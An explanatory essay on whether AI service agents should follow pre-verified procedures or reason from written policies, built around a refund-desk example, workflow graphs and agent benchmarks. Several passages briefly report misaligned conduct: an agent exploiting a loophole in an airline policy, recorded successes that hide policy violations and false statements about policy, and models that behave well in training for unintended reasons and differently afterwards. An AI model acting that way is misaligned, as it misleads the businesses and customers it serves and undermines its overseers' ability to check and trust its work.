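# Giving AI agents pre-verified procedures or having them reason from policies

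## Procedures, policies and the agents that use them

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that can use software tools as well as write text. A tool is a function that looks something up or changes something, such as finding an order or paying out money. The model receives its instructions, the conversation so far and a description of each tool as text, and it responds with either a message or a request to use a tool. When it requests a tool, the surrounding software runs the function, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model writes a closing message or the software reaches a limit on turns. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The software developer Simon Willison adds that the loop runs to achieve a goal. In September 2025, he suggested that engineers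 may have finally settled on this meaning of "agent", which had long had no agreed definition.

Businesses have begun to give such agents work that staff used to do under written rules. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such system handles more than 6,000 calls a day for client contact centres. An organisation that does this must decide how much to work out in advance. It can write out the steps, check them and have the agent follow them, or give the agent the rules, perhaps with the reasons behind them, and let it work out what to do in each case.

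### Policy and procedure

A policy is a statement of what an organisation requires, allows or forbids, and often why. It leaves the steps to whoever applies it. A procedure is a fixed sequence of steps, possibly with branches, written in advance for a type of case. Businesses also call it a standard operating procedure (SOP) or a playbook, and agent developers often package it as a skill, a reusable set of instructions that an agent loads for a type of task.

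Real documents mix procedures and policies. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) analysed three customer-service policies that researchers had written for testing agents. It put the share of procedural requirements, such as identifying the customer or asking for confirmation, at 67.4% for an airline and nearly 100% for a retailer and a phone company. The share of requirements that steps follow a set order was under 5% for the airline and the retailer but 54% for the phone company, whose support staff diagnose a fault, give an instruction and then verify the result. An agent that works from a policy may therefore still find many steps in it.

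A procedure is pre-verified when people, software or both have checked it against stated tests before use. Balaji and colleagues had a language model draft procedures for ten business domains and asked five contact-centre workers to review each one for logical structure, coherence and suitable complexity. Only four of the ten passed every check with every reviewer. Tests like these can establish that a procedure runs from start to finish and makes sense to people who do the job, but not that it gives the right answer for every customer. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *STAGE* that a mistake in building or validating a procedure can lead the system to enforce the wrong steps systematically. Even so, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, expect a procedure that people have verified in several contexts to be more reliable than a plan the agent makes up on the spot, just as a tested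 library function is more reliable than freshly written code.

### A refund desk

Suppose an online shop puts an agent in charge of refunds. Its policy has two clauses. Staff may refund unused goods within 30 days, and they should treat fairly any customer whom a service failure has harmed. The shop also has a procedure, which a manager wrote from the policy:

1. Identify the customer.
2. Find the order.
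3. Check the date, and refuse if more than 30 days have passed since the order.
4. Check the condition, and refuse if the customer has used the goods.
5. Confirm the amount and the payment method with the customer.
6. Pay.

A customer who ordered a kettle 12 days ago and never opened the box gets the same refund whether the agent follows a procedure or reasons from the policy. An agent with only the policy might ask its questions in a different order, or ask one or two that the procedure leaves out.

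Suppose the shop's warehouse sends another customer's kettle to the wrong city, and it reaches her on day 31. She writes the same evening, with the box still sealed. An agent that follows the procedure stops at step 3 and refuses, but an agent that works from the policy also has to consider the fairness clause, and most people would expect it to find some remedy. The first agent has followed its instructions correctly, but the manager who wrote step 3 had not thought of late parcels.

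The policy has drawbacks too, so it isn't necessarily the better guide. "Fairly" could mean a refund, a voucher, an exchange or a referral to a manager, and the agent might choose differently on different days. The policy also leaves open when the 30 days begin. The manager settled that once, when writing step 3, but an agent with only the policy has to settle it every time. An agent with the policy will also consider a claim from a customer who writes on day 45 and falsely blames the courier, which an agent with the procedure will refuse outright.

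Agents sometimes find unforeseen solutions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) describes a flight-booking test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written, but the company's engineers judged its solution better for the passenger. An airline might not have been as pleased with it.

### Who chooses the next step

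Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024) distinguishes workflows, in which prewritten code directs the model, from agents, in which the model directs its own steps. Several designs fall between the two, and they are easiest to order by how much freedom the model has to choose the next step.

At one end, code makes every choice without a model, as in automated phone menus. Balaji and colleagues describe these menus as static decision trees, which enforce compliance but limit flexibility. A refund desk of this kind would be a web form that treats every day-31 parcel alike and cannot read the customer's explanation.

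A workflow graph uses a model within individual steps. Its nodes are steps, checks or decisions, and its edges determine which steps may follow each node. Luo and colleagues, who work at the bank BMO, built their system on the principle that "the LLM owns local meaning while code owns control". At step 4 of the refund procedure, the model would read a message such as "I opened it but never plugged it in" and return a finding from a fixed list, and code would then move to the next node. The bank's developers review the graph and freeze it before the first case. The customer whose kettle arrived late would still be refused at the date check unless the graph had an edge for late deliveries.

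Control can also be looser. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Compile, Then Page*, turn a procedure into a program and show the model only the part it is working on. For a set of banking tasks, that part was about 570 characters at a time, compared with roughly 10,000 for the full text. Software tracks the agent's place and records any action taken out of turn but does not block it, so the control comes from limiting what the model is shown. Balaji and colleagues tested a design that also presents one step at a time, but code selects the next step, which makes it closer to the workflow graph.

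An even simpler approach is to put the whole procedure in the prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, and rely on the model to track which step it is on. Strands Agents' *Introducing Strands Agent SOPs* describes a format that emerged inside Amazon, with steps written in ordinary language and the keywords MUST, SHOULD and MAY marking how binding each one is. It presents the format as a middle way between coded workflows and agents that organise their own work. Nothing outside the model would stop a refund agent of this type from paying before it had confirmed the amount.

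When a model is given only policy text, it also has to work out the steps. The standard test of this is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which simulates customer service desks. The agent gets a policy of a few pages and a set of tools, and another model plays the customer. The retail policy covers cancellations, returns and exchanges, and includes rules such as allowing an exchange only after delivery. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks closer to office work, such as handling the day's unread emails. The agent has to follow a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages, which is stored among its files. These handbooks contain procedures as well as rules, but the agent has to find out which of them apply.

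At the far end of the range, the model has no written procedure or policy and relies on norms it learned in training. A model told only to "handle refunds for this shop" would probably follow common retail practice, which may differ from this shop's. Training also matters when there is a written policy. The refund policy doesn't define "fairly", so an agent applying that clause has to supply the meaning itself.

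Some systems combine designs. Kang and colleagues let the agent choose its own actions, but before each reply a second model compares the conversation with a workflow graph and tells the agent the first step it has not yet completed. After each customer message, the software also blocks the agent's first unauthorised attempt to change a record. An agent that ignored the guidance and immediately tried again would get through, so the block is only a firm reminder.

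### Success, adherence and pass^k

The most common measure of an agent's work is task success, which concerns the result. Yao and colleagues compare the shop's database at the end of the conversation with the one correct final state, and check that the agent's messages contained the information the customer needed. Many later experiments take their cases from this test's successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025).

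Adherence is how closely the agent followed the prescribed steps, whether or not the result was right. A refund agent that pays the correct sum but skips the confirmation in step 5 leaves the same database as one that asked first. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own scoring. Skipping a step can have more serious consequences, as in Balaji and colleagues' example of a loan agent that omits the risk assessment and goes straight to approval, which satisfies the applicant but exposes the lender to risk. Their adherence score gives a conversation zero if any tool call is missing, extra or out of order. Otherwise, the score is the share of details, such as account numbers, that the agent entered correctly.

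The gap between success rates and adherence appears to be large. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, March 2026) examined τ-bench conversations by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, and reported that 27% to 78% of the recorded successes concealed some violation. The violations included false statements about policy and unanswered customer questions as well as missed steps, and a language model did most of the judging. The figures therefore suggest that success rates overstate how well agents perform, but they are less useful as a measurement of adherence itself. An agent can also adhere perfectly and still fail the customer, as the one that turned away the customer with the late kettle did.

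Scores also depend on how strictly a test combines its checks. Panavas and colleagues wrote an average of 12.7 checks per task, more than a quarter of them for things the agent should not have done, and they count a trial as passed only if it meets every check. Their best performer in July 2026, Claude Fable 5, passed 36.2% of trials. Allowing one failed check per trial roughly doubled the leading scores.

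Both measures describe one attempt, and agents vary between attempts, because a language model draws its words partly at random. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. To estimate it, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. For one task the estimate is

C(c,k) / C(n,k)

where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The denominator counts every group of k attempts that one could pick from the n, and the numerator counts the groups made up entirely of successes. Take a task that the agent completed in three of four attempts. For k = 2 there are C(4,2) = 6 possible pairs, of which C(3,2) = 3 contain only successes, so the estimate is 0.5. Squaring the success rate of 0.75 would give 0.56, which on average overstates the result when attempts are few. For k =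 4 the same task scores zero, since only one group of four exists and it includes the failure.

The related measure pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k attempts. It suits work where someone can pick the best of several tries, as programmers often can. A refund desk gives each customer one answer and pays out on it, and the next customer with the same problem expects the same treatment. A single success shows that the agent can do the job, but the shop also needs to know how reliably it does so, which pass^4 measures. As Anthropic notes, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

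That arithmetic assumes that every task is equally hard, but results from real models don't fit that assumption. On the τ-bench retail tasks, Cao and colleagues recorded a success rate of 0.79 for GPT-5, a pass^4 of 0.58 and a pass@4 of 0.92. If the failures had been spread evenly across tasks, pass^4 would have been about 0.39. Instead, GPT-5 got 58% of the tasks right every time, 8% wrong every time, and the remaining 34% right in some runs and wrong in others.

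That last group is awkward for a business. If an agent always fails on the same kinds of case, the business can send those cases to staff. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an average success rate cannot distinguish such an agent from one that fails at random equally often. The paper also measures whether an agent takes similar steps each time, because varying steps make its compliance harder to audit. Across 15 models, it found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

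### What the shop needs to know

The manager of the refund desk would first want to know whether an agent makes fewer errors with the six steps or with the two clauses, and whether the answer changes with a stronger model. The manager would then want to know which costs less. That presumably depends on the number of cases, because writing and checking a procedure takes staff time before the first case, while working from the policy takes extra reasoning on every case.

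A procedure that was correct when it was verified can become outdated. Suppose the shop extends its returns period to 60 days for Christmas, and someone updates the policy page but forgets step 3 of the procedure. The agent will keep refusing returns on day 40, with full adherence and complete consistency. If nobody has updated the test cases either, its success rate will also look excellent. How long a procedure stays correct, and who notices when it no longer is, are separate questions from how well an agent follows it.

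## How a policy is turned into a checked procedure

The manager of the refund desk wrote six steps from two clauses. Before code can control an agent's path through them, someone has to turn the text into a workflow graph with every condition spelled out. Engineers call this compiling the policy, after the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. In *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues at Alibaba, 2025), experts write the procedure as source code. Newer systems tend to have a language model draft it. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a median time of under five minutes and an average cost of under $3 per workflow with the model GLM-5. Most of the effort goes into deciding what the policy means and checking the draft.

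### Compiling the refund policy

Compilation starts with a list of the requests that customers make. The manager was thinking of a customer who no longer wants a purchase, but a refund desk also hears from people whose parcels came late or who want to know where their money is. Kang and colleagues use GPT 5.4 to draft their graphs and instruct it to give each type of request its own branch, plus one branch for requests that the policy doesn't support and another for those that must go to a person. Without those last two branches, the software would have to put an unusual message in a category that doesn't fit.

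The conditions and thresholds come next. "Within 30 days" needs a starting event and a rule for whether the thirtieth day counts, and step 3 of the manager's procedure specifies both. The manager could instead have counted from delivery, and the customer with the late kettle would then have got her money. The word "may" also needs a decision. The clause permits staff to give a refund, while the manager's procedure requires one for everyone who passes the checks. Longer policies call for many such decisions. Kang and colleagues counted 28 requirements in the 136-line retail policy of τ²-Bench, three of which apply specifically to returning a delivered order. The order's status must be "delivered", the customer must confirm the order number and the items, and the refund must go to the original payment method or an existing gift card.

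Some steps must come before others because they supply information that the later steps need. For example, the agent can't check a date until it has found the order. Other steps, such as the date and condition checks, can run in either sequence. Xu and colleagues have each step declare what information it uses and produces, so that software can check that every route to a step supplies what that step needs. In their example, a medical workflow retrieves a patient's record only if the risk score is high. A later step that applies to all patients may need that record, which would be missing for low-risk patients.

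Each step also needs a tool, unless the model can complete it in conversation. Finding an order and paying are easy to match to tools. Checking that a kettle is unused is harder, because no database records whether the customer has boiled water in it. Kang and colleagues accept the customer's word for choices and consent, but they count a fact as established only when a tool result confirms it. They also warn against conditions that no tool or data can establish, since every customer who reached such a step would be transferred to a human agent. The policy doesn't specify whether the shop should take the customer's word about the kettle or pay only after the warehouse has inspected it.

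Drawing the branches means giving every possible finding a next step, including "unclear" and "the payment failed". Kang and colleagues require each check to test whether the condition holds. A check that tested only whether the agent had looked at an order's age would come out true even if the order was far too old.

Suppose the manager decides to take customers' word on the condition of the goods and to send late deliveries to staff. The compiled policy might then look like this, with the executor of each node in brackets:

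1. Sort the message (model). A refund request goes to node 2 and anything else to node 9.
2. Find the customer and the order (code, using the order database). If nothing matches, go to node 9.
3. Compare the dates (code, clause 1). If no more than 30 days have passed since the order, go to node 5, otherwise to node 4.
4. Check the courier's record (code, clause 2). If the parcel arrived after the promised date, go to node 9, otherwise to node 8.
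5. Ask about the condition of the goods (model, clause 1). "Unused" leads to node 6, "used" to node 8 and "unclear" to node 9.
6. State the amount and the payment method and ask for a yes (model). A yes leads to node 7 and anything else to node 9.
7. Pay (code), but only if the case record shows a pass at nodes 2, 3, 5 and 6. If the payment fails, go to node 9, otherwise end.
8. Refuse, citing the clause (model), and end.
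9. Escalate (code), which means stopping and passing the case, with the findings so far, to someone with authority to decide it.

The code now refers the customer whose kettle arrived on day 31 to a person. It refuses the customer who falsely blames the courier on day 45, because it relies on the courier's record rather than the customer's claim.

Before the graph goes live, the team runs test cases through it, and someone who knows the business reviews it against the policy. The team then freezes a numbered version. After that, neither staff nor the agent can change it without issuing a new version, and the shop can trace a decision made in March to the version in force at the time.

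### STAGE

The bank BMO is running an internal pilot of its workflow-graph system, STAGE, which Luo and colleagues described in August 2026. To build a graph, they first divide the bank's instructions into segments. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8 for the graphs they tested, helps extract rules, actions and the routes between them. The next stage identifies which rules each task needs, which of the bank's registered tools it will use and which facts later tasks will reuse. The rules are then grouped into nodes according to how much the model that will run them can handle, and each node gets a fixed answer format. Software checks the format, the coverage of the policy and the connections between nodes, and people review, approve and freeze the result. The bank has not released its prompts or code, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers had to correct.

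When a case arrives, a program called the coordinator runs the graph. It gives the model one node's instructions, the tools for that node and the current facts of the case. The model reads the documents or talks to the customer and judges what the evidence shows. At a decision point, it must choose a finding from a declared list and supply its evidence. If the answer is in the wrong format, the coordinator rejects it and the model may get another attempt. Otherwise, the coordinator follows the edge for that finding.

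The model keeps no conversation history between nodes, so the coordinator stores facts, such as an order date or an earlier finding, as named variables. Each node receives a copy of these variables and can change the stored values only through its formatted answer. Another software layer controls which private documents a node may open.

Luo and colleagues compared STAGE with a single agent that used the same model and had the complete policy. They used four inexpensive models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemma 4 26B A4B and Amazon Nova 2 Lite. They tested all four on three public benchmarks, and all but Gemma on two of the bank's own workflows, each with about 50 synthetic cases. STAGE did better in all 18 comparisons. The table gives the range across models for pass^3, which here means the share of cases an agent got right in all three runs.

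| Workflow | Graph | Single agent | STAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral abuse (public) | 6 stages in sequence | 73.0–88.0% | 88.5–95.5% |
| Retail (public) | 5 nodes, 1 decision | 27.5–60.0% | 65.0–72.5% |
| Telecom (public) | 13 nodes, 2 decisions | 25.0–32.5% | 57.5–92.5% |
| Card disputes (bank) | 26 nodes, 9 decisions | 24.0–54.0% | 70.0–96.0% |
| Payslip fraud (bank) | 25 nodes, 5 decisions | 17.6–27.5% | 62.7–82.4% |

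Two further experiments kept the graphs fixed and changed one feature at a time. When every node received the whole policy, pass^3 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the telecom tasks fell from 72.5% to 25.0%, the same as the single agent's score. When the model could choose its own next node, it fell to 20.0%. A correct graph therefore improved Haiku's score on these tasks only when code also chose the route and hid the rest of the policy. GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell less with the full policy, from 92.5% to 70.0%, but dropped to 45.0% when the model chose its own route. Stronger models might lose less, but Luo and colleagues chose low-cost ones.

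In the longest card disputes, single agents reached the right outcome without any forbidden action in 72% to 77% of runs, depending on the model, but they never completed every required operation. STAGE did both in 70% to 91% of runs.

The tests score agents on doing what the existing policy requires, so the results provide little evidence about cases that the policy's writers did not foresee. STAGE cost between 0.8 and 14 times as much to run per case as the single agent. Luo and colleagues did not measure how much work it takes to write, check and maintain the graphs.

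### What the checks can show

Software can check much of a graph before it is used on any cases. Kang and colleagues check that each file has a valid format, that the tools it names exist, that a path leads to every node, and that every tool that changes a record comes after a node that authorises its use. The only warning, across three graphs of 104 to 158 nodes each, was that the telecom graph had no route to the tool that turns roaming off. A person had to read the policy to decide that the graph was right. The policy lets agents turn roaming on but doesn't authorise them to turn it off.

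Conventional programs do this kind of checking better than language models. In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) planted structural faults in sets of rules. Static checks, which examine rules without running them, found every fault. When language models reviewed code and prompts with 64 rules, they found an unreachable rule in only two or three of ten cases.

Test cases can catch errors that a structural check would miss. Handschuh and colleagues had a model turn a policy sentence like "claims above 500 francs need a receipt" into a formal rule, which software then tested on six cases hidden from the model. All five attempts produced a rule that passed, two of them after the model corrected a syntax error. A person still had to decide whether to adopt the rule, because a rule can pass every test and still be wrong in situations the tests don't cover. If the model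 had written "at least 500" instead of "above 500", only a claim for exactly 500 francs would have exposed the mistake. The refund desk could test its graph on last year's decisions, but a match would show only that the graph reproduces what staff did, including any mistakes they made regularly.

It is harder to test whether a graph is faithful to the policy, partly because there is no single correct graph to compare it with. From the same retail policy, BMO's method produced 5 nodes and Kang and colleagues' method produced 104. Xu and colleagues have a model invent cases and work through each one twice, once with the original text and once with the compiled steps. In a medical workflow, the compiled steps checked only that a referral existed. The two walkthroughs diverged on an invented case in which the referral came from someone not entitled to make it, and this showed which condition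 was missing. Without these and related checks, the system did 16 percentage points worse. However, the method misses an error if the model misunderstands a clause in the same way both times, because the results will match.

A model checking extracted rules can also miss omissions. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) covers rules about who may use which records. A language model compared each extracted rule with its source sentence and found 94.6% of 650 planted errors. But the most common genuine error was to record how two things were related and leave out the permission or duty between them. The model then had no rule to judge, so a separate set of fixed checks had to look for these errors. The manager's original six steps had a similar fault, because none carried out the fairness clause.

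The refund graph above also has a fault. If a customer plugs in a new kettle on day 3 and finds that it doesn't heat, node 5 leads to a refusal because she has used it. The graph has a valid format, every node is reachable, and no one gets paid without authorisation. It will also reproduce the outcomes of all last year's cases if none involved a faulty kettle. A reviewer might think of this case, but none of the automated checks would flag it.

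Mistakes like this matter more in compiled rules because software repeats them in every case. Australia's automated "robodebt" system for recovering welfare payments contained legal errors, and the government used it to raise hundreds of thousands of wrongful debts. A class action ended in a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion.

### Knowledge that the document leaves out

Even a faithful translation contains no more than the original document, and written procedures leave out much of what staff know. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (Nakayama, Sota and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an expense procedure in which the employee has to confirm that a purchase is under $250. The procedure doesn't apply if the purchase is over that amount, but the document doesn't specify what happens at exactly $250. It also doesn't specify which system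 holds the manager's contact details or which one to call for approval. An experienced employee knows these things or asks a colleague, but a model that turns the document into a skill may guess.

Nakayama and colleagues at IBM Japan developed a method in which the model checks the procedure for five things before generating the skill: what triggers it, what information it needs, whether its steps and branches are unambiguous, what it should produce, and what to do when something goes wrong. The model asks a person about each gap. A developer can also correct the skill directly, and the system compares the two versions to work out what the developer knew that the document didn't include.

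The system then sorts these additions. It adds clarifications, exceptions and business rules to the written procedure once a person has approved them, and puts technical details, such as the address of the personnel system, in a separate file. If the company later raises the threshold to $300, the model can write a new skill from the revised procedure and the file, and nobody has to explain again where to find the manager's email address.

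In a study of three workflows, the knowledge missing from the original procedures took up far more space than the procedures themselves. The originals were 21, 32 and 44 lines long. The revised procedures and the extracted knowledge together came to roughly 450, 500 and 380 lines, although a model extracted the knowledge and may have padded the text. The researchers then had the model write each skill three more times, using only the revised procedure and the knowledge file. They judged eight of the nine results equivalent to the version that a developer had corrected.

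A larger test, on eight workflows adapted from examples on the jobs site Indeed, was less encouraging. Claude Opus compared the regenerated skills with the corrected ones and found only 12% equivalent. It accepted 29% when it could consider the extracted knowledge, and 58% when it also had a report classifying the items by how consistently the model had produced them. The rise from 12% to 58% came from changing how the skills were judged, so it does not show that the skills got better, although the abstract presents it as an improvement. A more useful result for a business is that when the procedures were revised in three ways, the knowledge already on file covered 79.5% of the new gaps, so people would have had to fill only about a fifth.

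### Reasons and links to the policy

Some gaps can't be filled in advance with a fact. One procedure that Xu and colleagues compiled included the instruction to "use your experience" when deciding whether a mismatch between a company's name and its website was a typing error or a sign of a made-up business. The compiler could gather the relevant details into one step, but the model carrying out that step still had to make the judgement. With three different executor models, the compiled version resolved 62% to 64% of these cases, compared with averages of 82% to 85% across all eleven workflows. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) also warns that ambiguous or context-dependent wording can produce incomplete or incorrect rules. "Fairly" in the refund policy is an example of such wording. The graph sends late parcels to staff but doesn't cover any other way in which the shop might have let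 a customer down.

The reasons behind a rule are even easier to lose, because they contain no step to extract. Suppose the shop set its 30-day limit because it can't resell last season's stock at full price. Node 3 includes the limit but not the reason for it. An executor can then apply the limit but can't tell that it serves little purpose for a plain kettle that the shop sells all year. It also can't tell that a kettle with a Christmas pattern, returned unused on 27 December, is almost worthless despite being well within the limit. A new manager who wants to extend the period to 60 days won't know why the shop chose 30.

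Information can also be lost when machine-readable rules are translated into prose. Yu and colleagues worked with banking rules that already existed in both forms, with the prose version written for the agent's prompt. The prose omitted the order in which to try alternatives and the distinction between what must be true and how to verify it. Their compiled version keeps the official wording of each rule next to a method for checking it, and each check must return its evidence. If the bank replaces its customer database, its staff can rewrite the checking method without changing the requirement.

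Kang and colleagues keep a similar link by having the model cite policy lines for each planned step. If a note records that node 3 comes from clause 1, a reviewer can compare the two, the agent can tell a customer which rule it applied, and anyone who changes the clause can find the node to update. They also require the model to work from the policy back to the plan, assigning each requirement to a step or listing it as excluded, with a reason. The manager would have caught the missing fairness clause this way, because no step would have been assigned to it.

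A link to the policy can show only what the policy contains. Neither refund clause gives the reason for the 30 days, so the manager would have to add it to the policy while someone at the shop still remembers it.

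## How an agent reasons from a policy, and where it goes wrong

An agent that works from a policy does much of a compiler's work during the case instead of ahead of time. While the customer waits, it decides what the 30 days run from and what to do about a late parcel, and nobody reviews its reading of the policy before it acts. It has to find the relevant clauses, establish the facts, settle any conflict between clauses, choose an action and check it. A model may not take these five steps in that order or write each one down, and in the simplest designs nothing outside the model makes it complete them all.

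### The day-31 parcel

Finding the relevant clauses is easy when the policy has only two and both are in the prompt, but it can be most of the job in a long handbook. Panavas and colleagues describe handbooks in which a procedure in section 12 may depend on an authority defined in section 4, a template in section 18 and a deadline in section 9. Both refund clauses matter for the kettle that arrived on day 31. An agent that stopped reading after the first would refuse the refund, which is also the result of following the manager's procedure.

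The agent then needs the order date, the delivery date, the cause of the delay and the condition of the kettle. The shop's database and the courier's record should supply the first three, but the agent has only the customer's word that the box is still sealed. Which facts matter depends on the clause, so the agent may have to go back and forth between the policy and the records. For example, the cause of the delay is central to the fairness clause but irrelevant to the 30-day limit.

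Whether the clauses conflict depends on how the agent reads them. If the 30 days begin at delivery, the customer is well within the limit and the clauses don't conflict. If they begin with the order, the first clause doesn't authorise a refund, while the second still requires fair treatment. The agent could take the fairness clause as authority for a late refund, or only for something smaller, such as a voucher. Knowing the purpose of the limit would help, but the policy doesn't state it, so the agent has to guess from what it knows about shops in general.

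Several actions would then be defensible. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists considerations for choosing among actions with side effects, including avoiding irreversible steps, keeping actions proportionate and reducing bad surprises. At the refund desk, these would favour asking the customer to return the kettle and refunding them when it reaches the warehouse. If the agent doubted its authority to waive the limit, it could refer the case to the manager.

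Before paying, the agent should compare the planned refund with both clauses and confirm the amount with the customer. Afterwards, it should check the order record to see whether the payment went through, and report what it actually did.

### The argument from unforeseen cases

People who write a procedure can include branches only for circumstances they have thought of. The main difficulty is that nobody can list in advance all the facts that will turn out to matter. When the manager wrote step 3, for example, the route a parcel takes through the courier's network seemed unrelated to refunds. The number of cases is a smaller difficulty. Ten yes-or-no facts about a return allow 1,024 combinations, but a graph can treat most of them alike.

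A branch for "anything else" doesn't solve this, because it only receives cases that fit no other branch. The late kettle fits "more than 30 days", and a kettle that turns out to be faulty on first use fits "used". The agent refuses both returns, and no one at the shop learns that anything unusual happened. To catch such cases, the graph would need to test whether a rule still serves its purpose in each case. An agent that knows the purpose can apply that test to a situation no one imagined, which is the best reason for giving it the policy.

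Anthropic relies on a similar argument in training its own models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants its Claude models to have. Its argument is that the people who write rules can't foresee every case, and that strict obedience can do harm when a rule no longer achieves its purpose. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues generally prefer to cultivate judgement, much as an employer trusts experienced professionals to work without a rigid checklist, and they try to explain the rules they do impose. Ideally, Claude would understand a situation well enough to write the rules itself. Anthropic's previous constitution was a list of standalone principles. According to *Claude's new constitution*, the company changed its approach because it believes models need to understand the reasons for a rule to act well in new situations.

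Askell and colleagues also worry that a model trained to follow a rigid rule may learn something broader than the rule. If a developer trained a model always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when that doesn't benefit the person, the model might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping, and carry that into unrelated work. This concern is about training, and it doesn't obviously extend to a rule that a shop puts in a prompt, because a prompt doesn't change the model itself.

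The constitution acknowledges that rules are more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to identify, don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make a model harder to manipulate. Askell and colleagues think that rules make most sense when errors would be very harmful, when there is reason to doubt the model's judgement, or when the lack of a firm commitment would reward people for trying to manipulate it. Anthropic keeps a short list of things that Claude should never do. At the refund desk, a mistake over one kettle costs little, which favours judgement, but a customer can gain money by telling a persuasive story, which favours a rule.

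OpenAI made a similar move in October 2026, when it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. The first is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, but should still serve what people intend and accept human oversight. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new text that warns against two opposite mistakes. One is to follow instructions only literally, which makes a model least useful in the cases that people did not fully anticipate. The other is to decide privately what someone "really" wants, which replaces that person's judgement with the model's.

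Under the Spec, the model should raise the overlooked consideration and leave the decision to the person, and the same applies to instructions from developers. At the refund desk, the agent would tell the manager that the date limit seems to serve no purpose in this case, instead of assuming the shop would want to waive it. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers too obvious to show a model what to do in a hard case.

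More intelligent models may still need written rules. In March 2026, OpenAI argued that a capable model can often do without detailed rules in mathematics, where success is objective, but that intelligence alone can't determine which trade-offs to make between values. The word "fairly" raises the same problem, because however well a model reasons, it can't deduce whether this shop would rather lose the price of a kettle or lose a customer. OpenAI also said that a model rarely knows a user's full situation, and that specific guidance helps it treat similar cases consistently.

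OpenAI compares its Spec to a written constitution, which can't anticipate every case and so needs rulings to supplement it. A shop could similarly add the manager's decision on each unusual return to its policy. After a few years, the policy would contain many of a procedure's branches, though each would have come from a real case.

These documents describe how two companies want their models to behave, so they are evidence of what the companies believe, not of how well judgement works. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec.

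### Training models to consult a policy

Developers also train models to reason from written policy. In earlier training methods, the policy served only to label examples. People or another model judged answers against it, and the model in training saw the judgements but never the text, so it had to work out the rules from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that teaches the policy directly:

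1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They give it requests together with the relevant safety policy, and it writes out its reasoning about the policy followed by an answer. A second model that has the policy filters the results.
3. They delete the policy from the prompts and train the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the rules and reason about them without seeing them.
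4. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and the second model scores them against the policy.

In one published example, a user asked OpenAI's o1 model, in a simple cipher, for a payment method that the police couldn't trace. The model decoded the question, recognised it as a request for help evading the law, and refused. OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at refusing harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones.

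Those results concern single requests that a model should answer or refuse, which is very different from handling a return with several tools. The model had also learned OpenAI's own policy in training, whereas a refund agent first sees the shop's policy in its prompt. Practice at reasoning from one policy may well help with another, but the o1 results don't show whether it does.

Other researchers have adapted the method. OpenAI had not released its policies, so *STAR-1* (2025) wrote its own for eight categories of safety risk, each with an objective and rules for responding. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) has a stronger model reason about the policies and trains a weaker one on the results. Work at Anthropic gives some support to the idea that reasons carry over to new situations better than examples do. Training on demonstrations of good behaviour was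 often not enough, and the best results came from deeper training, such as teaching Claude to explain why some actions were better than others. Training on documents about Claude's constitution also improved its behaviour in tests that were very different from those documents.

OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that deliberative alignment helps but is "not a complete solution". A model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a situation that training didn't cover.

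### What happens with a long handbook

HANDBOOK.md, a test of office work by Panavas and colleagues at the data company Surge AI, measures how often agents apply a long document correctly. Its 65 tasks cover finance, human resources, insurance, logistics and medical billing. Experts in these fields adapted ten handbooks from real policies. The researchers then altered the rules for each task, for example by changing who may dismiss an employee or whether a laboratory result is valid for six or twelve months, so an agent can't succeed by remembering a similar policy. A typical run takes about 17 steps and 30 tool calls, and programs grade the final state of the files, messages and calendars.

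In one task, the agent has to schedule exit interviews at a university. It works from a 41-page handbook, a staff list, records of departing employees and a calendar that already holds 283 events. Three people need interviews, so the calendar must end with exactly 286 events. The agent also has to follow changes to the procedure that the handbook's author sent by email, so taking every page of the handbook literally would also be a mistake.

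The table shows the share of runs that met every requirement for the ten models tested at two levels of reasoning effort. Ten other models, tested at one level each, scored between 1.5% and 15.8%.

| Model (July 2026) | Default effort | Higher effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 34.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.5% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.5% | 21.5% |
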